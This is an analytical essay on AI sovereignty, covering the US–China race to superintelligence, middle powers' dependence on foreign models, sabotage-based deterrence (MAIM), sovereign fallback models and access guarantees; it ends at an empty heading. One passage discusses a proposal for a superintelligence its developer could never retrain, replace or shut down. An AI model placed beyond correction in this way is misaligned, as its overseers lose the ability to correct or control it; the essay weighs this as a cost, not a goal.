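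This view is bleakest for middle powers, states with substantial resources that cannot match the United States or China in AI. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, they have little chance of competing and little ability to stop the race. They could ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, their patron would have to develop superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a ruinous war. Even then, the ally would have "absolutely no recourse" if its patron later violated its sovereignty.

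An essay from the research group Forethought shares the worry, and imagines the United States producing as much as 99% of the world's output while countries such as Britain become its "supplicants". It suggests that middle powers use their current leverage to demand a superintelligence designed to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly proposes writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. The Forethought essay acknowledges that such a design would bind the United States only if it could never retrain the AI, replace it or destroy the data centres it runs on. Americans would therefore have to give up much of their own sovereignty to the AI.

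Today, a state can depend on foreign AI and still bargain with its supplier. The United Arab Emirates relies on American AI, yet Chatham House calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because it used its capital, energy and geopolitical position to obtain substantial concessions, including access to advanced models. An advocate of the argument could reply that these advantages would lose their value once an AGI-powered economy could produce capital and energy much faster than any other. That reply is consistent, but it holds only if the growth has already happened.

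### Which steps evidence can settle

Researchers can investigate whether AI multiplies labour and research without first agreeing on a definition of AGI. They can measure how much work AI systems complete without help and whether the organisations using them produce more.

The claim that gains compound is also testable, but it is ambiguous, because compounding alone does not widen a leader's relative advantage. Suppose one state's AI is twice as capable as another's, and both double in capability every year. After four years the leader is still twice as capable, and the follower is still one year behind. Now suppose that better AI speeds up the leader's research, so that its systems double in capability every year while the follower's double every two years. After four years the leader is eight times as capable. The argument holds only if the leader speeds up in this way, or if progress is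 so fast that even a constant one-year delay covers decades of weapons development.

Theft or imitation could close the gap in either case. Aschenbrenner himself feared that China would steal the key algorithms, or the finished model, from poorly guarded American laboratories. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* acknowledges that if progress levels off before AI can automate AI research, access to AI no longer determines everything else and the future becomes much harder to predict.

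National accounts will eventually test the economic half of the claim about strength. Current forecasts of AI's contribution range from little more than 1% of GDP over a decade to growth above 10% a year. The military half is harder to test without a war, and the hardest and most important part to test is whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner thought it could, by finding submarines with better sensors, sabotaging missile forces with tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

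The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A disarming first strike would have to work almost perfectly without ever being rehearsed against the real target, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. No sane government would risk its cities on such an untested plan, so Fearon expects that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* makes a similar point about Bostrom's threshold, which a state reaches only when it has reduced the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level.

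Fearon's argument seems right for the near future, but it applies to few countries. Most states have no nuclear weapons, and those under an ally's nuclear protection may depend on the same ally for AI. Nuclear weapons can deter an invasion, but they don't help much against a refusal to sell AI, because a state such as France cannot credibly threaten to bomb a company for closing its account.

The June 2026 order is only partial evidence that whoever controls AGI can set terms for other states, since Washington asked nothing of other governments. Threatening a cutoff would change their policies only if customers could not find a good enough substitute, which depends on how many suppliers exist and how far the others lag behind the best model. Both can be measured before anyone builds AGI.

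Whether states without AGI would lose "real choice" depends partly on how the term is defined. Few people would say that Japan lost its sovereignty by importing oil. The claim can be tested if it means that dependent governments abandon policies they would otherwise have kept. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) makes the milder claim that nations and alliances with relatively more control over their own AI will have a strategic advantage over those with less. This version doesn't require a final winner and is much easier to defend, but it describes the kind of power inequality that states have always lived with.

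### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If losing the race means losing its independence, a state that is falling behind has a reason to stop the leader while it still can. This reasoning is the basis of the strategy proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 report by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. The report compares a country that alone possessed superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

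The idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Suppose a government learns that a rival is close to an AI system that could give it a monopoly on power. A controlled superintelligence would serve the rival, and an uncontrolled one might threaten everybody, so the government prepares to disable the project. It might begin with covert operations that spoil a training run, and in the extreme it might physically damage data centres. If the threat works, the rival expects this and decides not to make the attempt, so the government never has to carry out the sabotage.

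MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that it will become "the default regime" as governments recognise the danger, but the proposal also calls for the United States to state its threat clearly. The wider strategy includes keeping advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and staying competitive in AI.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out the demanding requirements for this kind of deterrence. Each side needs red lines that it can monitor and has explained to the other, and it must be able and willing to sabotage the other's project. Security at the leading laboratories has to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to observe the work and interfere. Large training runs would make sabotage easier because they depend on big, conspicuous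 data centres. If developers learned to reach the same capabilities with much less compute, sabotage would be harder.

MAIM would protect states' independence by means that violate it. If Chinese agents corrupted a training run in Texas, or American agents disabled a data centre in Guizhou, they would be deciding what research another country could do on its own territory. That breaches Vattelian sovereignty even if nobody fires a shot. The threat alone is coercion in Krasner's sense. A defender of MAIM could answer that a monopoly on superintelligence would reduce every other state's independence far more, and that each superpower is also subject to the limit it imposes.

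Middle powers get less from this bargain. A country that cannot sabotage a superpower's project cannot veto it. If it hosts the superpower's data centres, it may also become a target in a contest it has no say in.

### Why the threats might not keep the peace

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), was an early critique of MAIM. Mazarr has since restated the critique and proposed an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

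He first questions whether the threat of attack is credible. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, and it is hard to believe that either would start a war over a computing project. The obvious reply is that a state could use covert sabotage, which needs no missiles. But engineers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy, so the saboteur might have to succeed repeatedly against an alert victim. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats the feasibility of repeated sabotage as an open question.

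Governments would also struggle to decide when to act. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", at different speeds in different fields, so intelligence agencies would have no obvious threshold to watch for. A government that struck early might start a war needlessly, but if it waited for certainty, the leading state might already have an AI good enough to block the attack. The leading state would therefore have a strong incentive to hurry and to hide its progress, which MAIM is supposed to discourage.

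Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear deterrence was stable to the extent that neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so each could safely wait during a crisis. Under MAIM, safety depends on being ready to strike first, and waiting is dangerous. He and his colleagues foresaw a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's laboratories with near paranoia.

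*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is sceptical for other reasons. The threat deters only people who believe in it, and some important decision-maker may not know about it. Better hardware and algorithms would also make the arrangement temporary. The paper does not dismiss MAIM, however, because an unrestrained race carries its own risk of escalation, and even a temporary delay could give researchers time to solve technical safety problems. This argument is the best reply to Mazarr because it compares MAIM with the race that might otherwise take place, but it is persuasive only if sabotage would slow that race.

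Game theory gives some support to both sides. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) first models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do, while a country that sabotages alone gets 4 and leaves its victim with 0. Each country scores higher by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and get 1 instead of 3. In Root's initial model too, cooperation would produce the most growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

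That supports the prediction that rivals will interfere with each other's projects, but not the hope that the threat alone will be enough, since both sides in this model carry out the sabotage. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse. This is surprising for repeated rounds, which often help players in a Prisoner's Dilemma to cooperate. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*, summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, also uses game theory and concludes that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose.

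Mazarr would replace MAIM with Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, which amounts to a promise to respect each other's sovereignty in this field. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and above all make its infrastructure and society harder to damage. He argues that a slow and uneven transition would give leaders fewer reasons to panic. But Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, thinks the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge one another, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, argues that speed leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety.

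The risk of conflict depends heavily on what leaders believe. Karl Mueller, Mazarr's co-author on the earlier critique, points out that a state may attack because it fears a disarming strike that is technically impossible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) likewise warns that fear of "utter strategic subordination" could raise tensions even if superintelligence is far away. Mazarr reported that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to expect a sudden defeat, and that American officials assumed they were ahead and would stay there. This makes an American attack seem less likely, but the greater risk comes from a country that thinks it is losing.

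### Riding out the race

In April 2026 RAND published *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, in which Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, is itself a serious risk to the United States. They want the country to make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack on it would achieve little, and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They would not try to win the race or slow it down. Their aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep as many options open as possible.

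*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous assessment on a blog, gives a fuller account of the reasoning. A sprint for AGI makes sense only if America gets there first, the benefits arrive quickly and last, rivals refrain from preventive attacks, and society copes with the disruption. Each of these assumptions may be plausible, but a plan that needs all of them is fragile. If there were five such assumptions, each independent and 80% likely, the chance that all five held would be about 33%.

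The reviewer's main criticism follows from the claim that gains compound. AGI, unlike nuclear weapons, might improve itself, so a country that hardened its data centres and waited could survive the transition intact and still find itself too far behind to matter. The reviewer also doubts that the strategy would be cheap, and sees a contradiction in saying that nobody can detect the approach of AGI while proposing a new intelligence centre to detect dangerous uses of AI. The charge of contradiction is less convincing, because a new kind of cyberattack or drone swarm leaves evidence even if a model becoming "general" does not.

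Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience helps a nation compete, because one that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it manages the risks better than the winner does. That depends on how quickly the leader's advantage grows. A resilient follower has time to recover if AI progress depends for years on power stations, factories and human institutions, but it may not if AI research becomes almost fully automatic.

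Frelinger and Mueller wrote their strategy for a country that already has a leading AI industry to protect. A state that buys its models abroad can prepare its power grid and hospitals for AI-assisted attacks, but that would not stop a foreign supplier from cutting off its access to the models.

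## The view that states need advanced AI of their own

Many governments think a state that buys its models abroad should also have AI it controls. They can hold this view without believing in a decisive race to AGI. According to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), the French developer Mistral, Europe's best-known AI company, has criticised what it calls a "religious" obsession with AGI. Yet Mistral promotes itself as a frontier developer.

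Leaders were making this case well before June 2026. At a summit in New Delhi on 19 February, President Emmanuel Macron said "Hegemony from any quarter is not a fatality", meaning that nobody has to accept it. He thought France and India had both chosen independence, India with small models that run on phones and Europe with large ones, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026). Open Magazine's *India, France share same objective on AI innovation* reports that he said at another event in the city that neither country wanted to be "totally dependent on US and Chinese models". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had already warned at Davos of a choice between "hegemons and hyperscalers", the latter being the giant cloud companies. South Korea's lead AI strategist called for freedom from the "neo-imperialism" of the US–China technology race.

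Advocates have four main reasons for wanting sovereign AI, and each justifies building something different.

### A supplier can withdraw

The June 2026 order is now the standard example of withdrawal, but advocates could already cite others from related technologies. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes the Ukrainian sea drones that lost their connection in 2022 on the way to attack Russian ships in Crimea. Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service in the area, and Ukraine could not compel him to. In 2026 the satellite company Planet Labs indefinitely withheld images of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request, with case-by-case exceptions.

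Gupta worries more about a "soft kill switch", where a supplier secretly slows or weakens its service and then denies it. She gives no example of an AI company doing this to a foreign government. A careful customer could detect some of this by giving the model the same test questions every week. Weekly tests would not help much during a battle, which is the case she has in mind.

### A supplier can attach conditions

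India's purchase of Rafale fighter jets shows how a seller can keep some control over a product after delivery. France, which now campaigns for independence in AI, withheld the source code for the aircraft's radar, mission computer and electronic-warfare equipment, so India needs French permission to fit its own weapons.

With AI, the conditions could be commercial or political. *Frontier AI initiative*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, lists "unfavourable terms of trade" among the risks of dependence. Chatham House warns that a state that aligns with one superpower may have to adopt that power's standards, regulations and values, even where they conflict with what its own people want.

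Conditions on access are harder to observe than withdrawal of access. A government that gives in to a threat keeps its service, so a count of cut-offs would miss the episode. A domestic alternative might therefore be useful even if it is never used, because the government would lose less by refusing.

### Foreign models carry foreign law, language and values

The legal worry is mainly about data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data, even if they store it abroad. The Canadian government warned in a November 2025 white paper that such foreign claims put the country's data sovereignty at risk. Chinese suppliers are no safer, since China's National Intelligence Law obliges them to cooperate with the security services.

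A data centre in Toronto does not solve the problem if an American company runs it. But an American open-weight model on servers that a purely Canadian company owns and runs would be much less exposed. The legal argument is therefore stronger for a domestic host than for a domestic model.

Language is a better reason to train models at home. Macron said in Delhi that "AI that doesn't understand dialects is not AI for all". India is building models for its 22 official languages. According to Financial Afrik, this effort resonates in Africa, where governments hope for partners to train models in African languages. Singapore has a family of models for South-East Asia, and Spain's Alia covers Catalan, Valencian, Galician and Basque. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a project to build open models for all official EU languages, has received over 10 million GPU hours on four public supercomputers, equivalent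 to running 10,000 AI chips for about six weeks. None of this requires a frontier model, and a country can often adapt an open-weight model to its language for much less than the cost of training one from scratch.

Values are the hardest part to define. The European Commission's plans refer to democracy and cultural diversity, but authoritarian governments also want models that reflect their values. Chatham House points out that these governments could use sovereign AI to automate repression and surveillance. A model that follows its own government's values protects the state's choices, which citizens may not share.

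### A state with nothing to offer cannot bargain

Chatham House recommends that middle powers trade something AI companies need for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or compute. Britain let Google buy the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million, which Chatham House now calls "a major strategic loss". It wants governments to have the authority to block such sales.

A state can also bargain with assets other than a model. The Netherlands has leverage because of ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and the United Arab Emirates bargained with money and energy. A domestic model helps in a different way, by giving the state an alternative to the foreign supplier. If it can do 80% of what the foreign model does, the supplier can demand money or political concessions only for the remaining 20%. Even a second-rate model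 therefore has some bargaining value, though very little if the state could get the same 80% from a free open-weight model.

### What advocates want to build

South Korea's stated aims for domestic AI go furthest. It announced a $75 billion investment in June 2025, and its lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of the system depends on a foreign company or government. The European Commission hopes to approach the same goal through AI gigafactories, very large data centres whose steady demand would encourage companies to design, and eventually manufacture, European AI processors. It opened bidding for up to seven sites in July 2026. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* puts the public contribution at up to €10 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) puts the whole programme at €30 billion, but reports that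 funders had committed only about €1 billion and that the chips would still be American.

Some advocates think even this is too small. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), whose contributors include the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager, sets a target of 15% of global AI computing capacity by 2030, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year…*.

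Some countries have a national frontier developer. France has Mistral, which Macron said was worth €12 billion, and Canada has Cohere. Saudi Arabia's public investment fund owns HUMAIN, which invests heavily in Arabic models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, urges nations to own their AI infrastructure, according to French Tech Journal's *Special FT Wire Edition*, though his company would profit if they did. Critics elsewhere in the EU consider one national champion a weak basis for a continental strategy, according to *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026).

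Public bodies are trying to create more candidates. SPRIND, a German innovation agency, has a €125 million competition that gives ten teams 24 months of computing power and support. It expects to choose up to three winners in autumn 2028, each in a position to raise €1 billion. The Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge will fund a single project, whose model must be equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters (EuroHPC JU, 2026). A model's quality depends as much on its data and training as on its size.

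The least ambitious version of this view calls for a fallback for essential services. The government would ensure that hospitals, power grids, tax offices and the armed forces could keep working without foreign permission, and would let everyone else buy what they liked. Chatham House recommends real independence in such critical fields and "pragmatic dependence elsewhere". Japan has moved partway towards this by investing in Japanese-language models for government services while relying on American chips and cloud companies. Canada is spending on public supercomputers and a fund that helps users obtain compute, which could support either a fallback or more ambitious AI development.

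### A laboratory shared among states

Several states could also pay for a frontier laboratory together. European proposals usually invoke CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that more than twenty countries run together. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised a European AI Research Council that would similarly "pool all of our resources". CFG's *CERN for AI* argues that the investment needed to compete in large general-purpose models is too great for any one European participant. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that matching the leading companies by 2026 would take some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips.

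Others compare the idea to Airbus, the aircraft manufacturer that European countries formed to compete with dominant foreign producers. CERN produces scientific knowledge and shares it, whereas Airbus has to persuade airlines to buy its aircraft instead of Boeing's. A CERN-like laboratory could publish its models' parameters, which would protect its members from losing access but give them nothing exclusive to bargain with. An Airbus-like company could keep its models closed and trade access to them, but it would need to attract customers.

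Researchers have complained that the Commission uses CERN's name for much weaker plans. The computer scientist Holger Hoos and his colleague Morten Irgens want one research centre with long-term public funding and real independence. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises their argument that spreading computing investment across many sites is not enough.

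The latest attempt is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the Commission on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as a research laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), it is a non-profit whose private partners have promised €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding is over €1 billion and that work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027. CFG had expected a launch in the first quarter of 2026.

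The delay matters because, by CFG's figures, the cost of developing a frontier model rises 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, a budget that covers a whole frontier project would cover only about 8% of one two years later. CFG also cites an estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. EFAI's private funding averages €160 million a year, not counting the value of the public computing time.

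CFG answers that a non-profit laboratory need not copy its rivals. Commercial developers face pressure to "release or perish", so a public laboratory could try riskier research, particularly on making models more reliable, and hand successful projects to companies once private investors were willing to fund them. This could plausibly contribute something new, but it is less reassuring as protection against a cut-off, because a hospital that loses its foreign model needs a working replacement, and no one can predict when risky research will produce one.

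### What a fallback is worth as insurance

A hypothetical example shows how much loss a fallback must prevent to justify its cost. Suppose a state builds a $5 billion cluster of AI chips and writes it off over four years, at $1.25 billion a year, and that each year there is a 5% chance that a foreign supplier cuts the state off. A cut-off would then happen once every twenty years on average, and the state would spend $25 billion on clusters in that time. As insurance, the cluster pays for itself only if it averts at least $25 billion of loss per cut-off.

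Now suppose that the domestic model can replace only half of what the state lost. A cut-off would have to threaten $50 billion of damage before the cluster averted $25 billion of it. The chance of a cut-off matters just as much:

| Chance of a cut-off each year | Damage a cut-off must threaten if the fallback replaces everything | Damage it must threaten if the fallback replaces half |
|---|---|---|
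| 1% | $125 billion | $250 billion |
| 5% | $25 billion | $50 billion |
| 20% | $6.25 billion | $12.5 billion |

If the country lost $500 million for each day without foreign models, then in the 5% case a full replacement would break even with a 50-day cut-off, and a half replacement with a 100-day cut-off. At that rate, the eighteen-day suspension of June 2026 would have cost $9 billion.

Some of the things this calculation leaves out favour the cluster. It would be in use between emergencies, and if universities and companies paid $750 million a year for that use, the net cost would fall to $500 million and the break-even point to $10 billion of averted loss. A fallback might also make a cut-off less likely, since a supplier gains less by threatening a customer that can manage without it. And people sensibly buy fire insurance that costs more than the average payout, because they could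 not bear to lose their house. A government may likewise be willing to pay more than the expected loss to protect its hospitals.

The example also leaves out electricity and salaries, which would add to the cluster's cost. A crisis serious enough to end access to models might also stop deliveries of chips and spare parts, so the cluster would deteriorate when the state most needed it. Most importantly, if a ministry could switch to another foreign supplier within a week, or run an open-weight model on chips already in the country, the cluster's benefit would be limited to preventing whatever damage those cheaper measures left. The 5% is also a guess, since a single suspension of two models, for reasons that outsiders still dispute, is a poor basis for estimating how often such suspensions will happen.

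### Whether a lagging model is worth the money

The main objection to sovereign AI is that the state spends heavily on an inferior product. Companies and civil servants will keep using the foreign model as long as it is available, so the domestic one earns little and improves slowly. Even Chatham House, which supports sovereign AI strategies, says the EU "will not become a frontier AI leader". Gupta adds that the independence sovereign AI is meant to provide is partly an illusion. South Korea's sovereign model runs on Nvidia chips, and all of the more than 38,000 processors India has deployed under its national AI programme are foreign.

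Advocates reply that a fallback only has to be good enough for the job. A model that sorts hospital referrals or translates tax letters does not need to prove new theorems, and one that is a year behind the frontier may still do everything those services did with the best model a year earlier. Macron made a similar point in Delhi when he said, "The smartest AI is not the most expensive." Relying on foreign chips is less of a problem for a fallback than it seems, since a ban on new sales does not stop chips already installed from working. Building a model also trains people to repair, test and replace one. CFG fears that if Europe waits, entering the field will soon be prohibitively expensive.

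This reply is convincing for routine public services, but much less so where a state's AI has to compete with someone else's. A defender who uses last year's model to look for software flaws may lose to an attacker with this year's. The same is true of military planning, and of research if AI speeds it up as much as believers in a decisive AGI lead expect. In those fields a state would need AI close to the frontier, where sovereign AI costs the most and is least likely to succeed.

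## The view that dependence cannot be escaped, only managed

A state that cannot build AI close to the frontier will keep using someone else's for its most demanding work. Many analysts conclude that governments should accept this and bargain over the terms, while making sure they could cope if a supplier withdrew. Tanner and colleagues call this approach "managed interdependence".

This view starts from the premise that no country owns the whole AI stack. According to the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty*, the United States is spending nearly $12 billion to reproduce Taiwan's advanced chipmaking in Arizona, but the plants will be a generation behind Taiwan's by the time they are all running. China has spent $150 billion, partly on copying the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips, and remains several generations behind. If these two cannot buy independence,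 a middle power has little chance. This is a good argument against the full-stack sovereignty that South Korea's strategist wants, but a weaker one against a modest fallback for routine services.

Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, apply the argument to strong states as well as weak ones. They expect AI to frustrate middle powers' hopes of strategic autonomy, and perhaps to widen the gap between them and the great powers. But they also think the leaders will struggle to turn an advantage in AI into dominance, because they will still need other countries' resources and adopting AI will strain their own societies. If so, middle powers have a reason to bargain and resources to bargain with. Anyone who expects AGI to be decisive would reject the claim that the leaders will still need other countries, since an economy run by AGI might stop needing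 its partners.

### Choosing which dependences to reduce

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the choice governments face as a trilemma. A government wants control over its systems, access to the best foreign AI, and coherence among its regulatory, industrial, fiscal and diplomatic policies, but it cannot maximise all three. For example, a health ministry that insists on running every model in its own data centre gains control but loses access to any model whose developer will not share the parameters. The institute gives access more weight than most advocates of sovereign AI do, because it thinks a country that fails to use the best systems will be less able to defend itself and run its public services.

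*Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. It lists eight things a country needs for this, including compute, models, education, cybersecurity and safety frameworks. A government can improve its universities even if it needs a supplier's permission to import chips.

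To decide where to spend, Tanner and colleagues would ask four questions about each layer of the stack:

- Would losing it hold up all the others?
- Could the government improve its position within about three to five years?
- Are there real alternatives to the present supplier?
- If dependence is unavoidable, could contracts, diversification or technical design reduce the exposure?

Losing access to advanced chips would hold up everything else, and few countries could make their own or find another source within five years, so stockpiling them is sensible. Cloud computing is just as critical, but a ministry can write its software to run on several companies' clouds. India takes a similar approach, using Amazon, Google and Microsoft alongside a domestic provider and exploring alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Most of these suppliers are American, so India is better protected against one company's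 failure than against a decision by the US government.

Brookings and CEPS, the think tanks behind the report, both receive donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would gain if governments kept buying foreign AI. The report says the donations did not influence its findings. Woodward and Rogoyski, who had no funding from outside their university, reach similar conclusions.

In *AI and sovereignty*, the economist Allas (2026) adds that countries have reason for calm because they usually have more alternatives than they think. If Madagascar stopped exporting vanilla, food companies would use synthetic vanillin. Manufacturers can make the white pigment titanium dioxide by two processes that can use different ores. A driver without satellite navigation can use a paper map. As a last resort, a country can rebuild an industry from nothing, at great cost and over many years. Similarly,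 a ministry that lost its AI model could turn to a competitor's model, conventional software and extra staff, last year's model on its own machines, or, as a last resort, a national training programme.

Switching to a competitor is the cheapest of these options, but it works only if whoever caused the problem has no power over the competitor. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend at least two suppliers, preferably in different producer states, and an open-weight model as a fallback. For the defence ministry of a US ally, though, a Chinese supplier might be worse than none.

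### Having something to bargain with

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, while each keeps control of its own applications. It argues that their best opportunity is industrial AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where buyers may care more about who operates a system, and under whose law, than about price.

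Governments could create this market through their own purchases. Public authorities in the EU spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services. Half of one per cent of that would match the whole €10 billion public contribution to the gigafactories every year. Brookings wants participating governments to commit a fixed share of purchases in certain categories and to open their tenders to one another's companies. A supplier could borrow against those orders, as Airbus did against its launch orders. World trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, so the scheme would rely on the security exceptions in those rules. It would also need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible European and national instruments can provide only tens of billions.

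A country can also gain bargaining power by making something nobody else can. The World Economic Forum article says that ASML gives the Netherlands "effective veto power" over one part of the supply chain. That overstates Dutch freedom because, as Brookings points out, American export rules reach some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. Brookings also advises Europe, Japan and South Korea against using such positions to exert pressure, because doing so could provoke a confrontation. It hopes that mutual dependence will encourage restraint without threats.

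### Woodward and Rogoyski's layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski, who work on cyber security and AI at the University of Surrey, combine six measures. Each deals with a different danger, so a state that adopted only one would still face the others.

They want governments to negotiate **guaranteed access** to frontier models. This is the only measure that would keep the best AI available, and it addresses the danger that a producer state will suddenly or arbitrarily withdraw access. It would not help if the developer failed, which they consider possible because the leading laboratories have borrowed far ahead of their earnings.

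**Domestic inference** means running models in data centres that the state controls, at least for government and critical infrastructure. The estimated cost is tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than the cost of training a frontier model. Domestic inference protects services from a sudden cutoff and keeps sensitive data in the country. The state still has to import replacement chips, and the models it runs may be weaker than the ones it lost access to.

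The state should also keep its own copies of **open-weight models** to run in those data centres, and enough chips to run them. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 chips for that model. In July 2026 British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. Moonshot has since released a stronger successor, but a gap like that is a serious weakness in cyber defence.

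Keeping a copy of a model does not guarantee access to the next version either. China could stop its companies from publishing their best models, and in July Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Both governments could therefore obstruct a state that relied on downloading a new model each year.

**Regional pooling** helps countries that are too small to pay for all this alone. The EU already shares supercomputers, and in 2026 India gained one with Emirati money and American chips. The Blair Institute proposes that neighbouring states also bargain as a bloc for lower prices and guaranteed capacity. Pooling does not remove the dependence on foreign chips, and it would work badly in the most important emergency, an order that cut off every member at once, because they would all need the shared machines at the same time.

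**Talent** lets a state judge the models it buys and move its systems when a supplier leaves. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing and staff training would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. But skilled people can emigrate, and those who stay cannot restore access to a model once its supplier closes it.

The last measure is **basic cyber defence**, such as installing security updates, protecting passwords and monitoring networks. The AI-assisted attacks seen so far have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, so these precautions work regardless of who owns the attacker's model. Woodward and Rogoyski think a poor state would get more protection per pound from basic defence than from training models. These precautions would not help a hospital that has lost access to the model it uses to sort referrals, though, and updates cannot fix a flaw that only the attacker has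 found.

Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend regular tests in which critical services switch from the foreign model to the domestic one. Britain is already buying most of the six, yet its users lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 like everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the remaining exposure for a country so well equipped is mainly diplomatic.

### What a credible access guarantee would contain

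The Blair Institute recommends multi-year agreements with AI companies that include a minimum amount of compute for priority sectors, stable prices, audit rights and clauses against interruption. These agreements would protect a customer from a company that wanted to raise its prices or serve someone else first. They would not have helped in June 2026, because a company cannot promise to disobey its own government, and only the state that imposes export controls can guarantee a customer against them.

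Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies.

A country can manage its dependence on a foreign model by negotiating an agreement that requires notice before access ends. Suppose a tax authority loses €1 million for each day without its model and needs 60 days to move to a domestic one. If it loses access without notice, it loses €60 million. With 90 days' notice, it would pay only the cost of moving. The agreement would need an emergency exception, because no government would wait 90 days to cut off a model it thought was helping an enemy build weapons.

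Without published criteria, the producer state could call anything an emergency. One criterion might be a stated score on a test of hacking ability. Customers could then see a restriction coming and check whether the government applied the rule evenly to all developers.

The two governments could agree in advance on a list of hospitals, grid operators and cyber-defence agencies that would keep access during a suspension. The letter of 26 June did this for selected American organisations, which suggests that such exemptions are practical once the supplier knows who its users are. They would not work if the model were too dangerous for anyone to run.

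Someone other than the producer state has to decide whether that state broke the agreement. The US government is unlikely to let an outside panel overrule it on national security, but it might accept one that could award compensation. A stronger remedy would be a licensed copy of the model, held in the customer's country and unlocked if the service stopped. Developers would resist this because someone might steal the copy.

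*The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) goes further and proposes making sharing the default, so that a state would have to justify withholding AI, rather than its partners having to justify access. Countries that wanted more advanced technology would accept more transparency, with inspections and penalties for violations. Frazier acknowledges that everyone involved would give up some domestic control.

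### What the United States actually offers

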